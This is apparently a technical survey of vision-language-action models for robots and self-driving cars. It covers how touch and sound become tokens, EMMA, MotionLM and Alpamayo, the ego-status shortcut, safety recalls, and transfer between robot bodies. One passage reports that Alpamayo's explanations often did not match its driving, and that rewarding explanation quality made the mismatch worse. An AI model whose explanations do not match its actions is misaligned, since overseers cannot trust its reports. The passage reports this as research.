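Recent results with simulation are more encouraging. In *OpenViTac*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added 500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones. With the added data, π0.5 without touch inserted a USB plug in 8 of 20 real attempts, up from 3. *TacCoRL* (Ma, Liang and Yu, 2026) reports 72.5% success on four two-armed tasks for a policy with touch trained partly in simulation, compared with 50.0% for the baseline. Simulation reduced the need for robot data, but both teams still needed real demonstrations.

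Goldberg proposes combining learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", in which engineers divide the problem into modules, such as motion planning and control, that they can test and repair separately. This should make robots reliable enough for paid work, which then produces more data. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. That is about twice Xiaomi's total, but it comes from a narrow range of tasks, and Goldberg says that general-purpose robots need variety.

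### How touch, force and sound become tokens

A gel sensor is a soft pad with a small camera behind it, which films how the pad deforms when it presses on an object. Li and colleagues compared three ways to feed such readings into a model:

- An image encoder processes the picture of the gel, as it would any other picture.
- Software tracks markers on the gel, and a small network encodes how far each one has moved.
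- Software computes the contact force as six numbers, three for the force into the surface and three for the force along it, and a small network turns them into a token.

Other sensors measure pressure directly. In *TacVLA* (2026), a grid of 15 by 8 pressure readings becomes 36 tokens.

A single reading doesn't show whether a grip is starting to slip, so many models use a short series of readings. When Wu and colleagues replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, their policy became worse at judging hardness and weight.

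A contact microphone picks up vibrations through the gripper. *Audio-VLA* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records 44,100 samples a second and cuts the stream into one piece per control step, or 1,764 samples at 25 steps a second. It turns each piece into a spectrogram, using a 23-millisecond window that advances about 6 milliseconds at a time, and a pretrained audio network converts the spectrogram into tokens.

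Touch, force and sound signals arrive much faster than a large model can process them. *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) points out that a policy predicting an action chunk may use touch only at the start of the chunk, so it can't react if an object slips partway through.

Sensors also differ between robots, and a gel image has little in common with a pressure grid. *FTP-1* (2026) gives each type of sensor its own encoder, and all the encoders produce tokens in a common format for one shared network. This lets a model combine small datasets from different sensors.

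Recordings of people can help with the shortage of data. *TouchScale* starts with a policy that predicts how touch will change over the coming action chunk. Extra training on the paper's recordings of people raised the policy's average success rate on four real tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%. The recordings contain video as well as touch, so the gain doesn't measure the value of touch alone.

### What touch adds to the same model

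In one of the clearest comparisons, Wu and colleagues trained π0.5 with and without touch, separately for each task, and tested both versions on a real robot.

| Task | Successes without touch | Successes with touch |
|---|---|---|
| Sort objects by roughness | 10/20 | 19/20 |
| Pick out the empty can | 10/20 | 17/20 |
| Move a fragile chip | 16/20 | 19/20 |
| Assemble gears | 7/20 | 10/20 |
| Pull a drawer | 12/20 | 12/20 |
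| Insert a USB plug | 3/20 | 4/20 |
| Insert a block | 5/20 | 3/20 |
| Choose and insert a block | 4/30 | 5/30 |

The average rose from 41.0% to 54.6%, and most of the gain came from properties that a camera can't detect. All four vision-only VLAs scored 10 out of 20 on roughness and on empty cans, which is consistent with guessing between two answers.

Performance on the three insertion tasks did not improve, and each version succeeded in 12 of 70 attempts. This is surprising, because insertion is a standard example of a task that needs touch, and touch has helped another model with it. *ContactDP* (2026), a smaller policy for inserting connectors, succeeded in 40.0% to 70.4% of attempts with vision alone, depending on the connector. Adding force readings raised this to between 87.4% and 93.2%, and adding touch as well raised it to at least 95.8%. Wu and colleagues used different connectors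 and robots, but the contrast suggests that their VLA received useful information and failed to turn it into fine corrections.

In a smaller test by Wei and colleagues, contact sound raised the success rate for wiping a whiteboard from 20% to 60%, and for scooping five grams of oatmeal from 10% to 30%.

### When the extra signal does nothing, or does harm

Li and colleagues added touch to GO-1, a VLA pretrained without it, and tested it on unzipping a bag, stamping, wiping a vase and unscrewing a lid, with 15 attempts at each. Without touch, the model succeeded in 22% of attempts. When they fed force readings straight into the action module, success fell to 13%, a drop that could be due to chance. When they used images from a gel touch sensor instead, it fell to 2%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Many attempts failed before touch was relevant, because the robot grasped the object in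 the wrong place. The new tokens had drawn the action module's attention away from the target.

To address this, the team added a gate, a small network that learns from human labels to detect contact. Until the gripper touches something, the action module works as it did before. On contact, the touch token replaces the robot-state token as the source of the attention query. With force readings, this raised success to 39%.

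In other cases the model receives the signal but doesn't use it. Fan and colleagues tested this with sound, using eight simulated tasks and 50 attempts at each. In three of the tasks, identical speakers play a beep, music and barking at the same time, and the robot has to pick up the speaker playing the sound named in the instruction. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. A model without audio averaged 38.7% on these three tasks, and a model with audio tokens and ordinary training averaged 31.3%, even though its input contained all the information it needed.

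Behaviour cloning explains how this can happen. Most of each demonstration is the same reaching movement whatever the sound, so a model can achieve a low loss without learning when sound matters. Fan and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of demonstrations with similar scenes but different sounds and different actions, and added the loss

‖[v(ε, o, Wᵢ) − v(ε, o, Wⱼ)] − (Aᵢ − Aⱼ)‖²

Here v is the flow-matching prediction, which in their version points from the noise towards the action. The noise ε and the other observations o stay the same, Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the two sounds, and Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the demonstrated actions. If the model ignores sound, the first bracket is zero and the loss equals the full squared difference between the demonstrated actions. With this loss added, success on the three tasks rose to 92%, and the average over all eight rose from 38.25% to 66.25%.

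Touch is easy to neglect for a similar reason. *Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) argues that continuous video drowns out touch, which matters only during brief contacts. Its model predicts the touch reading from the wrist camera and gives the policy only the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, which is the information the camera didn't provide.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two studies of the same robot hand with opposite results. Touch raised success from 15% to 75% when the fingers had to pick up salt outside the camera's view, but lowered it from 95% to 82% in a policy that mainly chose where to reach and place things. Adding a sense therefore helps most when the next action depends on contact that the camera can't show.

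### One sequence or a separate fast loop

The simplest design puts touch tokens in the same sequence as the image and text tokens. In simulation, Wu and colleagues used one touch encoder and varied where its output entered π0.5. The model succeeded in 68.7% of attempts with touch in the VLM's sequence, 50.4% with touch used only to refine a partly generated action, and 48.6% with touch only in the action expert, the same as without touch.

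*Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, with OpenVLA-OFT, using touch to rescale the image features generalised more steadily than adding touch tokens. But when Wu and colleagues tried a similar method, it scored 56.5%, compared with 64.7% for tokens from the same encoder. The best design may depend on the model.

Tokens in the main sequence have to pass through the whole VLM, which slows the response. A separate loop for fast signals can avoid this delay. In the full version of Li and colleagues' model, the VLM processes images and text once for every three updates of the action module, which responds to new touch readings within 0.04 seconds. With the fast loop, success rose from 39% to 50%. There were only 60 attempts per version, so this gain could be chance, but the combined gain from the gate and the fast loop (22% to 50%) is too large for chance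 to explain.

The two designs suit different problems. To pick out an empty can, the model has to connect touch data with the instruction, and it has time to do so. Freeing a jammed zipper requires a quick correction but little use of language. A robot could use both designs, with slow touch tokens in the VLM and a fast loop for corrections.

### The reply from vision

Those who rely on cameras argue that vision reveals more about contact than sceptics think. Figure argues that a humanoid can learn from everyday video because its viewpoint and body resemble a person's, although how well finger movements transfer is a separate problem. π0 folded shirts without touch sensing, and DreamZero made progress on untying shoelaces.

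The 2026 tests by Wu and colleagues also include strong results without touch. InternVLA-A1.5, the best vision-only model on their real robot, moved the fragile chip without breaking it in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 19 for the model with touch. It pulled the drawer 13 times, compared with 12 for the model with touch. It averaged 43.1% overall.

A model may also be able to estimate force without measuring it. *FD-VLA* (2026) replaces the force reading with a learned token, which worked better on three tasks, with 30 attempts each, than feeding in the measurements. Training still relied on real force data, so the result supports leaving the sensor off the finished robot more than learning from video alone.

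More demonstrations can partly make up for the lack of touch. After training on the 500 simulated demonstrations, π0.5, which uses only vision, matched the touch model at inserting the USB plug, with 8 successes each in 20 attempts, and came close at assembling gears, with 10 successes to the touch model's 12. When the researchers changed the lighting, π0.5 fell to 4 successes with the plug and 8 with the gears, while the touch model fell to 6 with the plug and stayed at 12 with the gears.

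## Token-based models in self-driving vehicles

Developers of self-driving cars also disagree about whether cameras are enough. One group feeds camera images to a large model that outputs a path directly, an approach called end-to-end driving. The other keeps intermediate results that engineers can inspect, such as a list of nearby objects and a map of the lanes. This second group usually adds lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves.

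The traditional design uses separate programs to detect objects, map the road, predict what other road users will do and plan a path. Engineers can test and repair each program separately. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that too little information passes between the programs, and that interfaces designed for expected situations may not suit new ones. If the detector reports only "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", the planner can't take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

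### EMMA: a path written as text

EMMA, a research model from Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, applies RT-2's approach for robot arms to driving. It is built on Google's Gemini and takes in camera images, a navigation command such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions. Everything except the images is plain text, including the car's planned path, which EMMA writes as a list of points measured in metres ahead of the car and to its side.

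In one published example, the car is pulling away and has reached about 4 metres per second. EMMA outputs 25 points along the car's predicted path, one for every 0.2 seconds. The first is 0.83 metres ahead and the last is 31.83 metres ahead. The last two points are 1.69 metres apart, which corresponds to a speed of about 8.5 metres per second, so EMMA predicts that the car will keep speeding up. Other software converts the points into steering and acceleration.

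Hwang and colleagues chose to write positions as ordinary numbers so that every task uses the language the pretrained model already handles, though special position tokens would make the answer shorter. The same model can detect objects, trace lanes and judge whether something is temporarily blocking the road.

EMMA can also generate an explanation of its path that names the important objects, their behaviour and its own decision. This improved planning by 6.7%, and placing the explanation before or after the path made no significant difference. An explanation that comes afterwards can't influence the path, so the benefit probably comes from learning to explain.

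Waymo compared EMMA, which uses only cameras, with two models that receive objects, lanes and traffic lights from lidar-based systems. On recorded drives, with the same training data, EMMA's error over five seconds was 0.68 metres, compared with 0.70 for MotionLM and 0.63 for Wayformer. A camera-only model can therefore compete on this test. Explanations and pretraining on 203,000 hours of Waymo's own driving reduced EMMA's error to 0.54 metres, but the other two models did not get the extra data.

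EMMA processes at most four frames at a time, and a version that Waymo optimised for speed makes three predictions a second. The path EMMA plans is also hard to verify, because it isn't guaranteed to be consistent with the objects the model lists.

### MotionLM: movements as tokens

Token-based models can also work with road users that other software has already identified. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes a Waymo model that takes in lanes, traffic lights and the recent movements of these road users. It predicts the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the same way that a language model predicts words.

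1. Every half second, the tokeniser measures how far a road user has moved along each of two axes. It sorts each distance into one of 128 bins between −18 and 18 metres, so a bin is about 0.28 metres wide.
2. It records the *change* from the previous bin. Speeds seldom change abruptly, so 13 values per axis are enough.
3. It combines the two axes into one token, which gives a vocabulary of 13 × 13 = 169.

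A car moving at a steady 10 metres per second covers 5 metres every half second, and the token for each half second means "no change". If the car slows to 8 metres per second, it covers 4 metres in half a second, which is 1 metre, or about four bins, less. Eight seconds of movement take 16 tokens.

At each step, MotionLM predicts tokens for all road users at once, based on everyone's earlier tokens. This prevents a mistake that Seff and colleagues found in models that ignore the order of events. Given that the rear car of a pair stops, such a model predicts that the front car will stop too, because the two often stop together in the data. MotionLM predicts that the front car will drive on. Seff and colleagues add that this approach rules out only influences that run backwards in time, and that recorded data can't establish causes in general.

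### Waymo's combined design

Lidar and radar are hard to add to a model like EMMA because VLMs have no pretraining on them. Hwang and colleagues note that lidar and radar data are much scarcer than images and that their encoders are less developed. A lidar scan is a cloud of points. Models commonly tokenise it by dividing the space around the car into cells and encoding the points in each cell as a vector.

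Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one encoder merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and embeddings. A vision-language model (VLM) trained with Gemini interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane is clear, the VLM can signal that the car should turn round. A decoder uses the outputs of the encoder and the VLM to predict traffic, draw a map and generate a path.

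Waymo trains this system end to end but keeps explicit representations of objects and lanes. A separate program on the car checks each path. The full models are too large to run on a vehicle, so smaller models learn to imitate them.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the whole system is safer than average human drivers, but it doesn't show how much lidar, maps, learned models and the final check each contribute.

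### Alpamayo: written reasoning and a continuous path

Nvidia's Alpamayo models are VLAs for cars. The version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) turns a 448 by 280 pixel image into 160 tokens, so seven cameras would produce 1,120 tokens per time step. An optional tokeniser first merges the cameras into three flat grids, which show the surroundings from above, the front and the side. The grids are cut into patches, giving 144 + 72 + 72 = 288 tokens regardless of the number of cameras. The main experiments used ordinary image tokens from two front cameras.

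Alpamayo-R1 predicts acceleration a and curvature κ (one divided by the radius of the turn) for 64 steps of 0.1 seconds. Recorded positions contain sensor noise, which made training on them harder. A simple model of a vehicle then gives the new speed v′ and heading θ′:

v′ = v + aΔt

θ′ = θ + κvΔt + ½κaΔt²

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a curve with a radius of 50 metres. After one step of 0.1 seconds, it is travelling at 9.8 metres per second and has turned by 0.0198 radians, or about 1.1 degrees.

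Nvidia trains the model with knowledge insulation. The VLM learns from paths encoded as 128 discrete tokens each, while a flow-matching action expert drives the car. Each prediction takes 99 milliseconds, and Nvidia has tested the model on city streets.

Before predicting a path, the model writes a short explanation of its decision. It learned to do this from 700,000 video segments, with labels that each name one decision and only the causes that were visible before it. On difficult recorded scenes, writing explanations reduced the path error from 0.99 to 0.87 metres.

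The model's explanations don't always match its driving. After supervised training, a rule-based check found that they matched in 62% of cases. When Nvidia used reinforcement learning to reward only good explanations, their quality score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the driving fell to 53%. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the car acted as it did. The share rose to 85% when Nvidia also rewarded matches.

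### GAIA: predicting driving video

Self-driving developers have so far used video prediction mainly to generate simulated data. Wayve, a British company, builds a family of such models called GAIA. GAIA-1 (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) turns video, text and the car's actions into discrete tokens and is trained to predict the next one. GAIA-2 (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses latent diffusion, which generates continuous codes from noise. It produces matching views from several cameras in British, American and German settings, and engineers can specify the weather, the road layout and what other vehicles do.

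Waymo (2026) has a similar model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates lidar data as well as video. It can simulate events that cars almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), how much realistic video improves planning itself, beyond supplying more training data, is an open question.

### The ego-status finding

For years, many researchers tested driving models on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. The model predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and its score is the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. This is an open-loop test, because the model's predictions never move the car.

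In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based systems, with Ego-MLP, a small network that used no cameras. Ego-MLP's only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and heading (its "ego status") and the navigation command. The researchers also measured how often each system's predicted path hit the edge of the road, which the usual scores did not include.

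| Model and inputs | Average error | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on at the same speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Ego-MLP: ego status only | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD: cameras only | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| UniAD: cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD: cameras only | 1.25 m | 3.8% |
| VAD: cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| VAD: ego status and blank images | 0.46 m | 3.7% |

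The network without cameras beat both camera-based systems on the usual measure. When VAD's images were replaced with blank ones, it could not detect any objects, but its error rose by only 9 centimetres. Multiplying its speed reading by 1.5 raised the error to 3.2 metres, so VAD's predictions depended far more on its speed reading than on its cameras.

One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. Useful perception can even worsen a model's score. When Li and colleagues also trained their own camera-based model to recognise the map, its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its collision rate during turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%.

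EMMA's error on nuScenes was 0.32 metres, or 0.29 with Waymo's extra data, which is only 3 to 6 centimetres lower than Ego-MLP's. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can solve many of these scenes by extrapolating past motion.

### Why adding history can make driving worse

Like robot policies, driving models that receive their own recent movements as input can learn to continue those movements and respond too little to the scene. Researchers call this causal confusion because the model relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of what causes that action.

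A training video might show a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, at ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the right action is to keep doing what the car is already doing. A model that copies its last action is therefore right 99.7% of the time and fails only when the light turns green. Its error is already so low that training does little to teach it what the traffic light means, which it would have to learn if it had no access to its own past motion.

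On recorded data, this causes an error in one frame in 300, but when the model is controlling the car (closed loop), a car that has stopped may never start again. Smaller errors can persist in the same way.

Li and colleagues saw signs of this during training. When given ego status, their model learned much faster, but its image features no longer concentrated on the road ahead. They conclude that the model had learned almost nothing useful from the cameras. All their tests were open-loop, so the results show that the model relied on the shortcut but don't measure how much worse a car would drive.

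*Alpamayo-R1* describes a failure that causal confusion would be expected to produce. Before reinforcement learning, the model would approach a stop sign, stop halfway and never set off again, even though its explanation was that it should accelerate. Nvidia attributes this to the mismatch between the model's explanations and its actions, so causal confusion is only one possible cause.

### What closed-loop tests have added

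For closed-loop tests, Nvidia's simulator AlpaSim builds 3D scenes from recorded drives and renders what the cameras would see from each new position. Nvidia used it to compare Alpamayo-R1 with a version that writes no explanations, in 75 difficult 20-second scenes.

The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, with margins of 3 and 2 points. The share with a close encounter with another road user fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margins. The average distance between incidents that were the car's own fault hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 kilometres). Explanations may therefore help the car stay on the road, but these results provide no evidence that they help it avoid other road users. The other traffic followed its recorded paths and couldn't react to the car.

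Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduces AlpaGym, which also uses the simulator for training and adds simulated road users that respond to the car. Training can then penalise errors that build up over time, which recorded data can't reveal.

### Scale and new places

More training data helps at first. When Nvidia trained a model with half a billion parameters on 100,000 video segments, its lowest error was 1.02 metres. This fell to 0.88 metres with 500,000 segments and 0.87 metres with two million. Nvidia kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model may have had too little training to benefit from the largest set. EMMA, a larger model, was still improving at 24 million examples.

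The evidence on model size is mixed. In Nvidia's tests, increasing a model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters reduced the error by 11%. MotionLM performed about equally well with 1 million and 9 million parameters but overfitted with 27 million.

Nvidia's latest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, while Alpamayo 1.5 Nano has 10 billion. Its weights were released in August 2026, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info*. Nvidia reports that the larger model scored 79.2 on questions about driving scenes, up from 74.2 for the smaller one, but that their path errors were almost the same (0.911 and 0.916 metres). In 913 simulated scenes, the larger model drove 1.50 kilometres between incidents and the smaller one 1.37, but the margins of 0.13 and 0.10 overlap. Nvidia suggests using the large model to train smaller ones that fit in a car.

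Nvidia tested how well Alpamayo-R1 transfers to new places using data from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries and more than 1,700 cities. It kept the test areas separate from the training areas, so the reported errors come from places the model had not seen. This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on memorised streets. But with so many cities in the training data, the test areas may closely resemble familiar ones, and driving in them is a much easier test than moving from one country to another. Measuring how much such a move increases the model's errors would require the same test in both countries.

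Moving a model to a different vehicle should be easier than moving it to a different robot arm, because nearly all cars move in the same way. Acceleration and curvature describe a path without reference to a particular steering system, and a car's own controller can follow that path. Camera positions and braking distances still differ between vehicles. The 288-token format removes dependence on the number of cameras, but that alone doesn't prove that a model will drive well in another vehicle.

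### Investigations and recalls

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars in Atlanta and Austin had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

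Two more recalls followed that month. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Days earlier, California had barred Waymo from its freeways. The state said three cars had driven into construction zones and a fourth had tried to pass a police car slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

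Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and a separate check on their planned paths. The sensors can measure the distance to a police officer precisely, but the car also has to interpret the officer's gestures. Waymo added a vision-language model (VLM) for unusual scenes like this. The incidents in which cars passed school buses don't show that the learned representation was at fault, because a car may have misread the stop arm, predicted badly or planned badly.

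Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras and requires a human driver to supervise it. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reprints a news agency report. An earlier investigation followed four crashes in poor visibility, when a camera-only car has no other sensor to fall back on.

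Tesla also runs a robotaxi service. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the regulator was reviewing a petition about these cars in October 2026 and put the affected fleet at about 1,000. The Waymo and Tesla cases can't settle the dispute over sensors, because the 2025 Tesla investigation covers supervised cars in a fleet hundreds of times larger than Waymo's.

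## Do skills transfer to a new robot body?

Robot arms vary more than cars do. They differ in length, weight, number of joints, gripper and camera position. Turning the shoulder joint by 10 degrees moves the gripper about 10 centimetres on an arm extended to 60 centimetres, and about 17 centimetres on an arm extended to a metre. A policy that learned the joint angles for reaching a cup with the first arm will miss the cup if it uses the same angles on the second.

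Many developers pool data from many robots because they expect a large model to learn what grasping or pouring has in common across bodies, and to apply it on a robot it has never controlled. Others think such a model learns a separate way of moving for each body in its data and fails on any other.

The best-known attempt to pool data from different robots is Open X-Embodiment, a dataset that many laboratories assembled in 2023. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that skills can transfer between robots, but also as a case where pooled data often added little to data from the target robot. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) points out that the dataset covers only a few dozen types of robot. Researchers can record in more kitchens fairly cheaply, but to add a new type of robot they have to buy or build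 one.

Developers use "transfer" between robot bodies to describe three very different achievements. The hardest is controlling a robot that was absent from the model's training data. In the second, a robot from the training data performs a task that the model learned only from other robots. In the third, a new robot learns quickly from a few demonstrations.

### Describing movements in words

LAP (Language-Action Pre-training; Zha et al., February 2026) trains a VLM to describe robot movements in ordinary words. A program writes the descriptions from recorded data, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

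1. It adds up the gripper's movement over an action chunk of 16 time steps.
2. It rounds the totals to whole centimetres and degrees, and drops any that round to zero.
3. It fills in a template, such as "move left 5 cm", and adds whether the gripper opens or closes.

If the gripper moves 0.31 centimetres left and 0.02 centimetres forward at each of 16 steps, the totals are 4.96 and 0.32 centimetres, and the description is "move left 5 cm". That description is correct for any arm, even if different arms need different joint movements to produce the motion.

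The descriptions are only a training target. An action expert, trained with knowledge insulation, generates the movements. The model has about three billion parameters and controls a robot at 25 Hz on a consumer graphics card.

To isolate the effect of the descriptions, Zha and colleagues trained three other versions on the same data and tuned each one. In the first, the VLM learned to predict FAST tokens, as in π0.5. In the second, the VLM had no action target of its own, as in π0. In the third, it wrote actions as digits, as in VLA-0.

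The tests used three robots that were not in the training data: a Kinova arm with seven joints, a YAM arm with six joints and a single external camera, and a Franka arm with an unfamiliar gripper and wrist camera. Each robot attempted two tasks, such as sorting objects into a basket or pulling a tissue from its box, with 20 attempts per task. LAP succeeded in more than 50% of attempts on average, about twice as often as the best of the other versions. With 120 attempts per model, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

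Five released models, including OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5, never succeeded on the new robots. This comparison is less informative because four of the five also did badly on the DROID robot, which was not new to LAP. Those four apparently need extra training for almost any robot. The fifth, a π0.5 trained further on DROID, matched LAP on the DROID robot but scored zero on the new robots.

Writing actions as text is not enough, because the version that wrote digits learned to output movements close to zero, even on the familiar robot. It had done well on LIBERO, so the problem appeared only with large and varied data. Zha and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the model settling on predicting small movements, and say that noise in large datasets makes it worse.

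It is less clear which property of the descriptions matters. They use words instead of abstract codes, but they also summarise the movement roughly instead of recording it in detail, which makes them easier to predict. A version that used codes to write a rough summary of each chunk would separate the two effects.

One of the three test robots was also only partly new. It had a different gripper and camera, but its Franka arm was familiar from DROID, the dataset that supplied 85% of the training examples. All three robots had a single arm, and Zha and colleagues have not tested two-armed robots or tasks that require fast reactions or extreme precision.

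They also trained larger models, with backbones of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. LAP's loss on held-out data kept falling as the models grew, while the FAST version's stopped improving and then got worse. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the held-out data came from the same robots as the training data. Loss is also a poor predictor of success. On recordings from unseen robots, LAP's prediction error was only 10% lower than the FAST version's (0.151 versus 0.168), far less than the gap in success rates would suggest.

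### Traces, prompts and separate modules

If descriptions in words help because they are the same for every body, other shared descriptions should help too. In July 2026, Sridhar and colleagues tested this by training VLAs to predict what they call behaviour-aligned representations: boxes around the relevant objects, short phrases for the next motion, or a trace of the gripper's future path across the camera image.

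In simulation, they trained models on three kinds of arm, then adapted them to other robots with 50 demonstrations per task. All three descriptions helped, and traces helped most. Excluding one task with little variation, the descriptions raised success by 5% when the model had only the target robot's data, by 15% when it also had 900 demonstrations per task from other robots, and by 19% when it had 3,000. The descriptions therefore seem to help a model use data from other bodies, as well as improving the policy in general.

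The gripper was a bigger obstacle than the arm. When the new arm had a gripper that appeared in the training data, 3,000 demonstrations from other robots were often as useful as 900 from the same robot. With an unfamiliar gripper, those demonstrations were much less useful. According to Zha and colleagues, RDT2, another 2026 model, can control new robots zero-shot, but only if they have the same gripper design and wrist camera as the robots in its data.

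Sridhar and colleagues also adapted their simulation-trained models to two real arms. Without descriptions, the simulated data added only 7% to task progress compared with using the real robot's data alone. Adding descriptions raised progress by a further 28%. The tests were small, with 10 to 30 attempts per task and robot. The simulated robots also shared the same camera positions, scenes and controller, which makes alignment easier than with data from different laboratories.

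Neither LAP nor these models need to produce the descriptions at run time. Learning to predict them apparently changes the model's internal features in a way that improves its actions.

X-VLA (2025) gives each robot its own soft prompt, a set of learned tokens that identifies the robot's body to the network, instead of looking for a description that all bodies share. This suits robots in the training data, but a new robot has no learned prompt. In the tests by Zha and colleagues, X-VLA moved smoothly and sometimes approached the object, but it never lined up the gripper well enough to complete a task. The same team lists X-VLA at 98.1% on LIBERO, the highest of 13 models, so a high score on a familiar simulated robot is poor evidence of transfer.

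*EgoX* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) separates the bodies further by giving each one its own tokenisers and action experts, connected by a shared transformer. The transformer can find similarities between bodies because the data format divides them all into corresponding parts. For example, the format records fingertip positions relative to the wrist, which makes a human hand comparable with a gripper or a tool.

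Niu and colleagues pretrained the model on data from people, real robots and simulated robots, then trained it further on each target robot. Across 13 combinations of task and robot, average task progress was 0.80 with pretraining and 0.63 without it. The gap was wider under conditions unlike the target robot's demonstrations (0.77 versus 0.53). This is good evidence that experience from other bodies helps. But the design can't control an unfamiliar robot without further training, because that robot's tokenisers and action experts would be untrained.

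### π0.7: a familiar robot with a new task

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, has about five billion parameters and learns from many robots, as well as from web data and human video. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, attribute its performance mainly to more detailed prompts. Besides the instruction, a prompt can include the next step in words, the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. It can also include subgoal images, which show what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

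These labels let the team train on slow and failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them. At run time, the prompt specifies the highest quality and no mistakes, and a separate 14-billion-parameter image generator produces the subgoal images. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality demonstrations improved the model when they were labelled but could make it worse when they were unlabelled.

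π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a pair of UR5e arms, even though Physical Intelligence had collected no laundry data with them. These industrial arms are much longer and heavier than the robot that supplied most of the folding data. Ten of the company's most experienced operators succeeded 80.6% of the time when they controlled the same arms remotely, but they made only 30 attempts, so their score has a margin of error of about 14 points. They had also never folded shirts with these arms, so the result doesn't show how π0.7 compares with skilled people who have practised.

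The training data included the UR5e arms doing other tasks, but not this one. Operators of the smaller robot usually tilted its gripper to press the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 grasped the cloth from above on the UR5e. The model evidently did more than replay the smaller robot's movements, though it may have learned that grasp in the UR5e's other tasks.

Transfer became harder as the difference between robots grew. π0.5 and π0.6 could set a table on a robot that had supplied no data for that task when several other kinds of robot had. But π0.5 did very poorly at transferring skills from the large arms to a smaller robot. π0.7 clearly outperformed both earlier models on a task transferred from a small two-armed robot to a single UR5e. Using gripper positions instead of joint angles made no clear difference to the earlier models. This fits the LAP results, where models using the same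 gripper coordinates differed widely in how well they transferred.

π0.7 could also combine familiar skills into new tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones with a cloth. Longer tasks exposed a weakness. Told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts and then failed to finish, as Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time. The team then used these spoken instructions to train a planner, which guided the robot about as well as the person had. The movements were apparently within the model's reach, and the missing part was the plan.

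Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% on new tasks and new combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. Variety in the data seems to matter more than quantity, since removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks lowered performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

### How anyone knows that a task is new

All these results depend on what was missing from the training data. Physical Intelligence collected its own UR5e data, so it can be fairly sure that the arms had never folded laundry. It also excluded recordings from its robots' earlier tests of generalisation.

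The air fryer is a harder case. Physical Intelligence had not deliberately collected demonstrations of the task, but it later searched its data and found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, as well as material from the public DROID dataset. It argues that these episodes look quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this, because the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is almost the same task with a bottle instead of a sweet potato.

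This weakens the claim that π0.7 assembled the task from unrelated skills. Still, the arm in the clip is a stationary Franka, while the test robot was mobile and had two arms. If the model did learn from that clip, it transferred a skill between quite different bodies.

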